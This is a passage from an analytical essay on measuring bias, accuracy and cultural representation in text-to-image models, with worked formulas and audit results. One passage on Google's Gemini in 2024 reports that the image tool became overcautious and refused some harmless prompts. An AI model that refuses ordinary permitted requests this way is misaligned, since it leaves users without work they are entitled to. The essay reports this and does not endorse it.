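To compare this with the workforce, the researchers ranked the professions by their share of women in the US and divided them into fifths. In the fifth with the most women, where the official average was 86.8 percent, 83 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 56 percent of DALL-E 2's fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". Both gaps were wider in the middle fifth, where women held 47 percent of the jobs but 32 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 6 percent of DALL-E 2's fell into those clusters. In the professions with the most Black workers, who held 22 percent of the jobs, 17 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and under 5 percent of DALL-E 2's fell into clusters associated with "Black".

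These models are now only of historical interest, but the method is still worth considering because it allows for mixed and ambiguous appearances and captures gender and ethnicity together. The comparison with labour statistics loses part of this advantage because it treats resemblance to images prompted with "woman" as the counterpart of being a woman in the workforce. The clusters also came from the models' own images, so they partly reflect stereotypes of each group in those images. A portrait of a woman who didn't fit the stereotype could have been assigned to a different cluster.

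Many later audits still use labels but interpret them more cautiously. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight models, treats its results as the proportion of male-coded and female-coded faces, which describes how a model depicts gender rather than anyone's identity. Balestri similarly calls DeepFace's labels proxies rather than ground truth. This seems reasonable, since viewers also go by appearance, but it makes the score depend on which visual features the classifier associates with women.

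### Classifier error and how to correct it

Even on this cautious reading, classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a classifier labels 98 percent of women correctly but only 85 percent of men, so that it mistakes 15 percent of men for women. If p is the true share of women, the share it measures is

m = 0.98p + 0.15(1 − p).

When half the people in a set of images are women, this gives 0.49 + 0.075 = 0.565, so the set appears to contain 56.5 percent women.

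Teo and colleagues deal with this by running the formula backwards. Their method, CLEAM (short for "classifier error-aware measurement"), solves for the true share:

p = (m − 0.15) / (0.98 − 0.15).

With m = 0.565, this is 0.415 / 0.83 = 0.50. In general, the evaluator subtracts from m the rate at which the classifier mistakes men for women, then divides by the classifier's accuracy on women minus that rate. CLEAM also gives a confidence interval, based on repeated batches of images.

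The size of the error depends on the true share. With the same classifier, a true share of 10 percent women would be measured as 23 percent, while 88 percent would be measured correctly because the two kinds of mistake would cancel out. An evaluator who checked the classifier on pictures of nurses might find nothing wrong, and then greatly overstate the share of women among engineers. The classifier would also understate progress. If a developer raised the true share from 10 to 50 percent, the measured rise would be 33 points instead of 40.

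Teo and colleagues tested the correction, CLEAM, on StyleGAN2, an older face generator. Crowdworkers labelled about 9,000 of its images and found that 64.2 percent showed women. A classifier with an average accuracy of 86 percent measured 53.2 percent, which CLEAM corrected to 63.6 percent. Even a classifier that was about 97 percent accurate was off by 5 percent of the true share. Earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32, 0.75 and 2.35 percent, all smaller than that error, so some of the reported progress may not have been real.

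Errors in the classifier's accuracy figures carry over into the correction. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs and found it close to the accuracy on generated faces, but that may not hold for every model and style. A weak classifier also makes the correction unstable. With accuracies of 80 and 60 percent, the divisor is 0.40, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in the measured share by 2.5. In a later summary, *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Modelling (NeurIPS 2023)*, Teo (2024) adds that the method handles only attributes with two values and still needs a classifier.

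The restriction to two values matters because gender is easier to classify than race or age. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that FairFace, another common classifier, is 97 percent accurate on gender, 90 percent on race and 73 percent on age. To correct a measurement of race, an evaluator would need to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

Skin tone measurements are less objective than they look because lighting and make-up change the colours in a picture. Balestri excluded eyes and lips from the measurement and adjusted for the colour of the light, but the women often wore blush, which made their skin register as darker. Make-up may therefore explain some of the apparent link between gender and skin tone.

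### What the laboratories have reported

Developers have sometimes published group shares themselves. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports them for the image generator released that March. OpenAI used prompts that didn't specify people's characteristics and asked for either an individual ("a doctor") or a group ("three construction workers"). For individuals, it reported 79 percent men and 21 percent women, compared with 86 and 14 percent for its earlier model DALL-E 3. By race, the individuals were 67 percent white, 19 percent Black, 5 percent Latino, 5 percent Middle Eastern, 2 percent East Asian, 2 percent Indian and 0 percent Southeast Asian. By skin tone, 59 percent had light skin, 29 percent medium, 12 percent dark and none very dark.

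OpenAI considered two other measures more useful. One was the share of prompts for which 20 attempts produced at least one person outside the most common category. For gender this was 46 percent, so for more than half the prompts about individuals, all 20 people had the same apparent gender. Even 19 men and one woman counted as mixed. The other measure was entropy, which was 0.27 for gender. A 79–21 split has an entropy of about 0.74, so OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. If so, most prompts must have produced nearly all men or nearly all women, which the overall shares don't show.

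The addendum says the data don't imply a single "correct" balance. But OpenAI planned to increase entropy and called it a key metric of progress towards "a more representative model". Since entropy is highest at an even split, OpenAI had in effect chosen to move towards one, without committing to a particular balance.

Google's paper on Imagen 3 is less specific. Google used classifiers to label perceived age, gender and skin tone in images generated from generic prompts about people, and published a summary score for each attribute, where lower is better. The gender score fell from 50.00 for Imagen 2 to 15.48 for Imagen 3, but this score doesn't show whether a model favoured men or women.

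More recent documents from both companies report no group shares. The image evaluations in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mostly count pictures that violate the company's policies, for instance on violence or sexual content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) mostly report which model's pictures people preferred. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 3 Pro Image mentions evaluations of "representation", but the model card has no results from them. Anyone who wants group shares for these models has to rely on outside audits.

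### Separating default shares from following instructions

A model may draw mostly men when asked for "a lawyer" but always draw a woman when asked for "a female lawyer". *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured these two behaviours separately, partly because of the controversy over diversity in Google's Gemini. The TikTok team tested nine models, now fairly old, using 246 prompts and 100 images for each.

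Their "representation bias" is the distance from equal shares divided by the largest possible distance. The group of 100 nurses, 80 of them women, would score 0.60. Their "content alignment error" is the proportion of images that a classifier labels as showing a different kind of person from the one in the prompt.

The two results could be very different. ByteDance's SDXL Lightning had a gender alignment error of only 0.002, so it almost always drew the requested gender. Yet its gender bias was 0.772, the second worst of the nine models and equivalent to a split of about 89 to 11. DALL-E 3 had the lowest gender bias, at 0.360, but a slightly higher alignment error of 0.019. An evaluator who tested only whether models follow instructions would have ranked SDXL Lightning first and missed its lopsided defaults.

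The skin-tone results are harder to interpret. The average alignment error was 0.668, which Jin and colleagues attribute to poor descriptions of skin tone in the models' training data. But their example prompts include "a black CEO" and "an Asian firefighter", while the classifier returns one of five bands of skin tone. Counting an error requires deciding which skin tone an Asian firefighter should have, and that decision may account for some of the mismatches.

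Jin and colleagues also call a model fair if its bias is below 0.2, a threshold adapted from the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb for deciding when two groups' results differ substantially. For gender, this means between 40 and 60 percent women. They note that a target could come from official statistics, but they assume equal shares. A model that matched the US workforce in the professions with the most women would have a bias of 0.74 and fail.

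### What a correct share leaves out

A model can meet its target for every attribute and still leave out a whole group of people. Suppose the targets are equal numbers of women and men, and of light-skinned and dark-skinned people. A set of 100 images showing 50 light-skinned women and 50 dark-skinned men meets both targets but includes no dark-skinned women. An evaluator can catch this by counting combinations of attributes, but that takes many more images because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups.

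Shares also don't measure how people look in the images. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 image systems, examines appearance separately. Its prompts specify the group, combining 14 terms for ethnicity or nationality with two for sex and eight occupations, and each system produces five images per combination. The auditors therefore set each group's share themselves, and counting people can't reveal whether the systems make one group more attractive than another.

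Skin tone also may not correspond to the groups that matter, and it is a loose guide even to race. In Balestri's audit, the people in Gemini's images averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 on the Monk scale, depending on the prompt, while those in GPT Image's averaged about 3.5. Gemini's people were therefore darker and more varied in skin tone, but DeepFace classified 96 percent of them as white, compared with 97 percent of GPT Image's.

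Measuring skin tone can completely miss a society's main divisions when they are based on religion, caste, language or region. If a religious minority makes up a fifth of a city and has the same range of skin tones as everyone else, a model could omit all of its members without changing the skin-tone score. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that they chose kinds of discrimination relevant to the Western world. Skin tone can still be useful elsewhere, since people can face discrimination for darker skin within a single ethnic group. But an evaluator who uses it because it is easy to measure may be counting the wrong groups.

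Finding a replacement is not easy. A classifier can't detect someone's caste or first language, and it can detect religion only through outward signs such as clothing. Counting those signs would reward a model for showing every member of a religion wearing them, and would miss people like the Muslim women without hijabs whom the participant from Kashmir wanted to see.

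## Representation as factual accuracy, and its conflict with diversity

Factual accuracy, the opposite of what Qadri and colleagues call incorrectness, is the match between something in a picture and something that exists or once existed. A model could meet every target share and still be inaccurate, for example by drawing the wrong tower.

Accuracy is the easiest part of representation to score because an evaluator can check a picture against an outside reference. A photograph can settle a disagreement about what the Lotus Tower looks like, but not one about whether a row of bearded men makes Pakistan look backward. An evaluator can also score accuracy one picture at a time, whereas measuring each group's share requires a whole set of pictures.

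The real counterpart may be a single object, like the tower, or a kind of object that can vary within limits, like the *mridangam* drum. It may also be a fact about people, such as that every pope has been a man. Facts about people can bring accuracy into conflict with group shares because they concern who appears in the picture.

### Linking a picture to an encyclopedia

A benchmark may contain thousands of pictures of things that the evaluator has never heard of. Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRE*, automated the search for the real counterpart. Their tool, CAIRe, works in four steps:

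1. The evaluator supplies an image and a list of cultures in ordinary words. These can be countries, but also religions or the cities of Indonesia.
2. The program turns the image into a list of numbers and finds the 20 most similar images in BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base with about six million entries.
3. Each of those images belongs to one or more entries. A photograph of a mango, for example, might belong to both "mango" and "fruit". The program compares the names of all these entries with the original image and keeps the closest.
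4. A language model reads the Wikipedia article for that entry, in some versions together with the image, and rates the image's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5.

Yayavaram and colleagues illustrate the linking with a photograph of a *pysanka*, a decorated Slavic egg. The candidates included "Romania", "Ukraine", "Easter", "Easter egg" and "Pysanka". The program correctly chose "Pysanka", with a similarity of 0.524, narrowly ahead of "Easter" at 0.516.

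The team tested the tool on two collections. One contains photographs of 68 rare things, such as *azulejos*, the painted tiles of Portugal and several other countries. GPT-4o generated the list of things and the cultures they belong to. The best version of CAIRe reached an F1 score of 68.9 out of 100, compared with 41.0 for the best model without the knowledge base. F1 combines the proportion of assigned labels that are correct with the proportion of correct labels that the tool assigns.

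The other collection covers ordinary subjects, such as breakfasts, weddings and funerals, in ten countries. People from those countries rated how relevant 200 photographs and 200 images generated by Stable Diffusion 3 were to their own culture. CAIRe's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.66 for photographs and 0.56 for generated images, where 1 is a perfect match. For generated images, the correlation ranged from 0.46 for Mexico to 0.68 for India. Without the knowledge base, the same model's correlations were 0.61 for photographs and 0.52 for generated images. Looking things up in the knowledge base therefore helps a lot with rare objects but only slightly with everyday scenes.

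These tests concern relevance rather than accuracy. CAIRe could alert an evaluator that a picture meant to show Sri Lanka scores 2 for Sri Lanka and 5 for China, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in the object itself. In the version that did best on rare objects, the language model receives only the Wikipedia article, not the image, so a picture of a badly deformed Lotus Tower would get the same score as a photograph if the program linked it to the right entry. The rubric also combines several qualities in one number, since the top score requires an "immersive, accurate, and respectful understanding" of the culture.

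### Where the method breaks down

The program found the exact entry for 86 percent of the images of rare things. All 68 of these things had Wikipedia articles, though, and an object known only to a small community may not have one. Yayavaram and colleagues also ran a harder test, with thousands of categories, in which only the exact entry counted. The program's first choice was right for 24 percent of foods, 22 percent of animals, 16 percent of plants and 12 percent of artefacts. The right entry was among the 20 candidates for 62 percent of foods but only 28 percent of artefacts. The low figures for artefacts are a serious weakness in a cultural test, which is likely to involve many clothes, tools and instruments.

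Most of the errors on the rare things came from gaps in the knowledge base. The program linked a *Namahage*, a demon-like figure from Japan, to *Oni*, a Japanese troll, and it linked a *thangka* painting to Tibetan art in general. Yayavaram and colleagues point out that such mistakes usually have little effect on the relevance scores, because the articles have similar content. But an evaluator checking whether a *Namahage* looks right has to compare it with a *Namahage*. The program also always chooses the closest entry, so an object a model invents will get the name of a real one.

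Even when the team eliminated linking errors by supplying the correct Wikipedia article for every image, the best F1 score rose only to 77.7, so much of the remaining error comes from the rating step.

Accuracy is even harder to judge for practices with no single correct form. An encyclopedia article about a festival like Nauroz, which the Pakistani participants knew in different forms, will describe some versions and leave out others, partly depending on who edits it. An accurate picture of an omitted version could still get a low score.

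One alternative is to look for things that can't be right. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) used three open models to generate 30,000 images of people doing ordinary things in different periods. For each prompt, a language model listed objects that would be out of place and wrote a yes-or-no question about each. Three vision-language models then answered the questions about each image by majority vote. The errors they found included headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. Recognizing such errors doesn't require detailed knowledge of the period, but the method finds only errors on the language model's list.

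### The Gemini images of February 2024

The best-known conflict between accuracy and diversity involved the image generator that Google added to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks it had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to draw white people. Google stopped it from generating any images of people, a pause that Morris (2024) covered on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

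The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as sexually explicit pictures, and wanted it to work for users all over the world. He explained that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical or cultural setting should get what they asked for.

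Raghavan said the tuning had not allowed for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless prompts. He did not explain how the tuning worked.

An evaluator who counted only group shares would have scored the soldiers as a success. One who checked only the uniforms and helmets might also have missed the error, which was in who was wearing them.

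### Measuring the cost of asking for diversity

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much accuracy text-to-image models lose when a prompt asks for diversity. The researchers asked GPT-4o for famous historical events and the kinds of people who took part. GPT-4o then used Wikipedia passages to label which racial or gender groups were present and which was dominant. This produced 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93 percent correct.

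For each entry, the team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for a picture that showed the participants' faces, using a plain prompt and two versions with an added phrase about diversity. The FairFace classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders. The main accuracy measure is the percentage of groups that the picture correctly showed as present or absent. The team also compared the number of groups in the picture with the number that took part.

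These are the results for race with DALL-E 3, with the second measure converted into a number of groups:

| Prompt | Presence or absence correct | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asks for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Adds that anyone can have the role, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same addition, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

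Asking for diversity lowered accuracy by a little over eight percentage points. Wan and colleagues also report a 182 percent increase in the divergence from the true level of diversity, which averages a rise of about 57 percent for race and about 307 percent for gender. The race results are more reliable, because the gender divergence started from a very low value and one of the two gender results for DALL-E 3 is identical to Stable Diffusion's in all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

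Even the plain prompt seems to add 1.3 groups, but some of these may be classifier errors. If a classifier is 90 percent accurate on race and its mistakes are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of mislabelling at least one face in a picture of ten white people. Such errors don't easily explain the increase after a request for diversity, because the same classifier labelled both sets of pictures.

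Accuracy often fell when diversity increased, but not always. The number of racial groups in the picture rose in 55 percent of the race-related cases, and accuracy fell in 64 percent of those.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose, in which a language model adds relevant facts to the prompt. Accuracy rose above that of the plain prompt, even though the new prompt still included the phrase about diversity. The team describes this as improving accuracy while preserving diversity. But the pictures also had fewer extra groups than those from the plain prompt, so it would be more exact to say that the added facts overrode the request for diversity. Most users presumably want that for a historical event.

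### Scoring facts and fairness separately

Every question that Wan and colleagues asked had a factual answer. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness benchmarks often confuse factual correctness with fairness, and it uses different questions to test each. The two are hard to separate. The paper's abstract gives Gemini's pictures of the Nazi era as an example of output that is "factually plausible yet socially harmful", but an earlier version, *Fact-or-Fair* (2025), called the same pictures incorrect. The details and figures below are from the earlier version.

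The team collected 19 American statistics, including unemployment, crime and life expectancy. In objective queries, a language model has to name the gender or race with the highest or lowest value. An image model is given a definition of the statistic and has to produce a portrait of someone representing the highest or lowest rate. Subjective queries concern individuals. A language model might have to help a security guard decide which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted, while an image model has to draw someone likely to shoplift. The principle is that a statistic about a group shouldn't decide a question about an individual, so a fair model should choose each group equally often.

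The factual score is the percentage of answers that match the statistic. The fairness score combines the evenness of the answers, E, with their similarity between "highest" and "lowest" queries, S:

fairness = E + S − E × S.

These are the factual scores on objective queries and the fairness scores on subjective ones, out of 100:

| Model | Factual, gender | Factual, race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
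|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (text) | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 58.4 | 30.3 | 96.4 | 84.9 |
| Midjourney | 48.9 | 25.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 52.0 | 22.5 | 98.6 | 74.4 |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 49.1 | 23.5 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

(The paper gives 30.4 for FLUX's fairness on race, but this doesn't follow from the formula and matches a figure for something else. The table has the recalculated value.)

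Guessing would give a factual score of 50 for gender and 25 for race, so the image models, which are all now old, did little or no better than chance. Their fairness scores are much higher, but these don't necessarily indicate diversity. A model that drew a man every time would score 100 for fairness on gender, because its answers would be the same for "highest" and "lowest". SDXL-Turbo scored 74.4 for fairness on race, but only 39.8 for evenness.

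The factual score for images is also questionable, because the group with the highest rate of an attribute may not include most of the people who have it. Suppose 20 percent of people are poor in a group of 10 million, and 10 percent are poor in a group of 60 million. The smaller group has the higher poverty rate but only two million poor people, while the larger group has six million. A model that drew poor people in their true proportions would show the smaller group a quarter of the time and get a factual score of 25.

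### How large the conflict has to be

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurate and how even a model's answers can be at the same time. Suppose a question has k possible answers, of which one is right, and the model gives the right one a fraction a of the time. The answers are most evenly spread when the model divides the remaining 1 − a equally among the k − 1 wrong answers. Evenness therefore cannot exceed

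−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / log k.

With four racial groups, a model that is right 25 percent of the time can have a perfect evenness of 1. The maximum evenness falls to 0.90 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.60 at 75 percent, 0.31 at 90 percent, and 0 at 100 percent.

The proof is correct, but it depends mainly on the assumption that only one answer is right, in which case varied answers must include wrong ones. Many facts about people, however, are proportions. If 86.8 percent of nurses are women, an accurate set of pictures of nurses has to include some men.

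A simpler limit covers these cases. Total variation distance, the fraction of images that would have to switch groups, obeys the same rule as distance on a map, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. So for any set of images,

distance from the facts + distance from the target ≥ distance between the facts and the target.

For nurses, with an even split as the target, the right-hand side is 0.37. The set with 80 women reaches this minimum (0.07 + 0.30). No set can have a lower total, but an evaluator can choose how to divide it. For popes the minimum is 0.50. If a profession is half women, the minimum is 0 and there is no conflict.

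### Does the prompt settle the matter?

Both limits apply to a single prompt, which leaves open the reply, implicit in Raghavan's statement, that a good system can be accurate when a historical prompt fixes the facts and diverse when an open prompt does not.

GPT-4o was near opposite ends of the trade-off between accuracy and diversity, depending on the question. On objective queries about gender, it matched the statistics 96 percent of the time and had an evenness of 3 out of 100. On the basic subjective queries, it matched them 54 percent of the time and had an evenness of 97.

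Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested image models in a similar way. Their benchmark has 20 open prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", 20 for which they treat gender as fixed, and 20 for which they treat race as fixed. A model loses precision if it shows groups that a prompt rules out, and recall if it leaves out groups that a prompt allows. Most models had high precision but poor recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall, with some loss of precision. The team then had Llama 3, a language model, decide which attributes each prompt left open and rewrite the prompt accordingly. This improved both precision and recall for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so for these prompts, images could be made more diverse without becoming less accurate.

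However, someone still has to decide which prompts have fixed attributes. Friedrich and colleagues treat an attribute as fixed if the word implies it ("actress"), if a rule requires it (popes) or if the historical record contains no exceptions (American presidents). They acknowledge that other categorisations would be valid, and some of their choices are hard to defend, such as listing "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race. Letting Llama 3 decide is also risky. The model repeatedly completes a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt, so if it usually describes a housekeeper as female, the rewritten prompt could turn a stereotype into an instruction.

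Evaluators could also disagree about whether a prompt calls for a particular gender. *FairImagen* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias, uses a blacksmith as an example of a role with a historically justified gender and counts extra women as errors. Friedrich and colleagues leave the gender of a "craftsman" open. A picture of a woman at an anvil could therefore lose points under *FairImagen*'s scheme and gain them under Friedrich and colleagues' scheme.

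"President of the United States" is a borderline case. Every president so far has been a man, but no rule requires it. A user illustrating a chapter on past presidents needs a man, while one illustrating a novel about the next president may not. Both could type the same words, so the prompt alone doesn't determine whether the picture has to match the historical record.

The facts are less definite for "Roman legionary". Friedrich and colleagues treat race as fixed here, using the categories African, East Asian, Indian and Western. But the Roman empire included North Africa and Syria as well as much of Europe, and the make-up of its legions varied by place and century. An evaluator who accepts only Western faces could therefore mark an accurate picture of a North African recruit as wrong, while one who wants equal shares of the four categories would expect a quarter of the legionaries to be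 East Asian.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used historical prompts that name an activity and a period, such as farming in the seventeenth century, but no place. They had a language model estimate plausible shares of each race and gender to judge the people in the pictures. Most people in the seventeenth century lived in Asia, so an image model that drew only European farmers would be neither accurate nor diverse.

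For each such prompt, an evaluator can record the range of group shares that the evidence allows and count only results outside that range as errors. For popes, the evidence allows only men. The range for ethnicity is fairly wide for Roman legionaries, and wider still for a seventeenth-century farmer in an unspecified place.

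## Representation as including what is characteristic: missing and unspecific elements

An accuracy check does not catch two failures that people readily notice in pictures of their own culture. One is missingness, where something they expect does not appear. The other is a lack of specificity, where everything in the picture is real but would fit many other places equally well. For example, a picture of a street with a bus, some shops and a few palm trees may contain no mistakes, yet nobody from Colombo would recognise it as their city.

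### One picture or a thousand

Sometimes a missing element is a fault in a single picture. People who know Hindu weddings may expect a picture of the vows to show a sacred fire, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. But the Sri Lankan participants who noticed that beaches were missing were complaining about a set of pictures. Most of Sri Lanka isn't beach, so a single picture of the country doesn't need to show one, but a set of a thousand should include some.

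The number of pictures also determines how much an absence shows about the model. If a model draws a beach in 5 percent of its pictures of Sri Lanka, a set of 20 will have no beach about 36 percent of the time. An evaluator who finds no beach in 20 pictures can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model's rate is below about 14 percent. With no beach in a thousand pictures, that limit falls to 0.3 percent.

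To score missingness, an evaluator can write a list of expected elements and calculate recall:

recall = listed elements that appear at least once / all listed elements.

Suppose the list for Sri Lanka is a beach, a railway station, a post office, a tea estate, a Bo tree, a Naa tree, the national bird, a Buddhist stupa, a Hindu temple and a plate of rice and curry. If six of the ten appear somewhere in the set, recall is 0.6.

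This score rises with the number of pictures. An element that appears in a fraction p of a model's pictures will appear at least once in n pictures with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected recall is the average of these probabilities over the list. If five of the elements each appear in 20 percent of the pictures, three in 1 percent, and two never, expected recall is 0.55 for 20 pictures and 0.80 for a thousand. Evaluators can therefore compare models on this score only if they use the same number of pictures for each.

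A model could also achieve full recall by putting all ten elements in one picture and drawing tea estates in the other 999. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting how often each element appears as well.

Deciding who writes the list of characteristic elements is harder. If the list omits Hindu temples, a model that never generates one is not penalized. Researchers have taken their lists from knowledge bases, photographs and the communities being depicted.

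### CUBE: a list from a knowledge base

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, automatically built a list of about 300,000 entries for their benchmark, CUBE. It covers food, landmarks and art (including clothing) in Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. A program started from general entries in the knowledge base Wikidata, such as "dish", followed links to more specific entries for up to four steps, and kept those with a country attached. It reached *filone*, an Italian loaf, through "bread". GPT-4 Turbo then removed entries that didn't belong, and GPT-4 added popular ones that were missing.

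The team used the list to measure cultural awareness, which is whether a model can draw a particular thing when asked, and cultural diversity, which is whether it draws a range of things when the prompt leaves the choice open.

For awareness, the team chose 1,000 popular items and had three people from each country judge whether the item pictured belonged to their country, how well it matched its description, and how realistic it looked. This is mainly a test of accuracy. For food, Google's Imagen 2 scored 3.4 out of 5 on matching the description for the United States and 1.9 for Brazil, while the open model Stable Diffusion XL scored 3.7 and 1.5. For landmarks, both models scored 4.0 for France, but for Nigeria Imagen 2 scored 2.4 and Stable Diffusion XL scored 1.9.

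For diversity, the prompts named only a kind of thing, such as "tourist landmarks". The program matched each of eight images to the closest item on the list and noted its country. The team measured variety with the Vendi score, which converts the similarities between images into an effective number of different ones. If two images count as identical when they come from the same country and as completely different otherwise, the basic version is

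diversity = exp(−Σ p log p) / N,

where p is each country's share of the images and N is the number of images. Eight dishes from eight countries score 1. Six American dishes and two Italian ones score 0.22, because they are as varied as 1.75 equally common countries. The team then multiplied this by the images' average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a program that its developers had trained on people's preferences. With a quality of 0.27, the American and Italian dishes would end up with 0.06.

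Imagen 2 had the best country-level result for food, with a diversity of 0.59, a quality of 0.27 and a final score of 0.15. Stable Diffusion XL had the best for landmarks, with 0.65, 0.22 and 0.14. Kannen and colleagues take such low final scores as evidence that models fall far short of the world's cultural diversity, but much of the shortfall in the scores comes from the quality estimate. At a quality of 0.27, even eight dishes from eight countries would have scored only 0.27. A diversity of 0.59 is equivalent to nearly five equally common countries among eight images, which is not obviously bad.

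A varied set of images can also leave out much of the world. Eight landmarks from eight European countries would receive the maximum score for country-level diversity, even with every other continent missing. The team's separate continent-level score would reflect this gap, but identifying the missing countries would require a recall score. Because the prompts named no country, these scores also don't measure variety within a country, such as whether a model draws the same dish every time someone asks for Nigerian food. The team examined that separately.

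The models are now outdated, but one result is still useful. Accuracy and realism were moderately correlated, while diversity was only weakly correlated with either. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the diversity of a set of images seems to be a different quality from the accuracy of its images.

### DIG In: photographs as the list

Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, used photographs of everyday objects from around the world instead of a list of names. Their program converts every picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together, and draws a ball around each photograph. The ball extends to the third-nearest other photograph, according to *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024), a follow-up. Two measures use these balls:

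- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. It stands for realism.
- Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image. It stands for diversity.

Coverage is a kind of recall in which every photograph is an item on the list. GeoDE, one of the photograph collections, supplied 180 photographs of each object from each region. If a model generated 180 realistic pictures of a single type of West Asian stove, and these fell inside only 27 of the 180 balls, precision would be 1 and coverage would be 0.15.

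The team calculated both measures for each region as a whole (the Region Indicator) and for each object in each region (the Object-Region Indicator). A third measure, the Object Consistency Indicator, uses CLIPScore to check whether the requested object is in the picture. The indicator is the tenth-percentile score, because the lowest-scoring pictures were the most informative.

The five models, all from 2023 or earlier, did about equally well for every region when the prompt named only the object. Adding the region usually lowered both precision and coverage, and Africa, West Asia and East Asia scored below Europe and the Americas. Generated cars "in Africa", for instance, were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert landscapes, which were rare in the photographs. Naming a country instead of a region generally restored some of the variety.

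The result for Africa reversed when Dollar Street replaced GeoDE as the comparison set. GeoDE consists of pictures that residents took under strict rules about how much of the frame the object fills. Dollar Street concentrates on poor and remote places and often shows more of the background. Adding the region to the prompt improved the scores for Africa against Dollar Street, probably because the stereotyped pictures resembled its photographs. An evaluator who had only Dollar Street could have concluded that the prompts made the models more representative.

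A low coverage score can also mean that a set of images lacks something nobody would list as characteristic, such as an unusual camera angle. Coverage for dogs tended to be lower in West Asia, where GeoDE has more dogs photographed from above, lying by grass.

### Lists that communities write

In the most recent approach, the people depicted choose the photographs. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports work with three disability organisations: one for blind and low-vision people in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States. Each organisation assembled 400 photographs showing how its community wants to appear, sorted them under themes such as education and employment, and described what mattered in each. The organisation for blind and low-vision people held a workshop with 16 people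 and consulted more than 50 while producing and reviewing the photographs.

The researchers turned some of the descriptions into prompts and generated pictures with three models, including Imagen 4 Ultra and GPT Image 1. A designated leader from each organisation rated the pictures from 1 to 5. The leader of the Kenyan blind organisation wanted to see learners with their hands correctly placed on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates. This leader would rate such a picture highly even if the device was imperfect, whereas the same picture would have scored fairly low on an accuracy check.

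Existing metrics agreed only weakly with these ratings. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, CLIPScore scored between 0.02 and 0.13, and CAIRe, the tool that links pictures to an encyclopedia, scored between 0.08 and 0.17. A small model trained on each leader's ratings scored 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. The best existing metric scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

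These scorers are of limited use for detecting what is missing. They rate one picture at a time, so they can't detect that a thousand pictures never show a blind teacher. To spare the leaders distress, the researchers also screened out most pictures where the disability was missing entirely, so the scorers were given few examples of the most serious kind of absence. A list of how people want to appear also differs from a list of what is there. The Pakistani participants who wanted electricity poles and stray cats in their pictures might have disagreed with an organisation that chose only flattering photographs.

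### When an absence is erasure

Few people would say that a model without beaches has erased Sri Lanka's beaches in any morally serious sense. If it never showed Tamils or Hindu temples, many would call that erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, explain the difference in a definition with six components. It is meant for language systems, but it carries over to pictures fairly easily. For the Tamil example, an evaluator would specify:

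- the target, meaning who or what disappears: Tamil Sri Lankans
- the object of analysis: the thousand pictures
- the base knowledge that the output ought to reflect: who lives in Sri Lanka
- the background conditions, meaning harmful patterns that the output shouldn't repeat: a history of discrimination against Tamils
- a better alternative: a set that includes Tamils in ordinary roles
- the de-emphasis: how the target is less prominent than in the alternative

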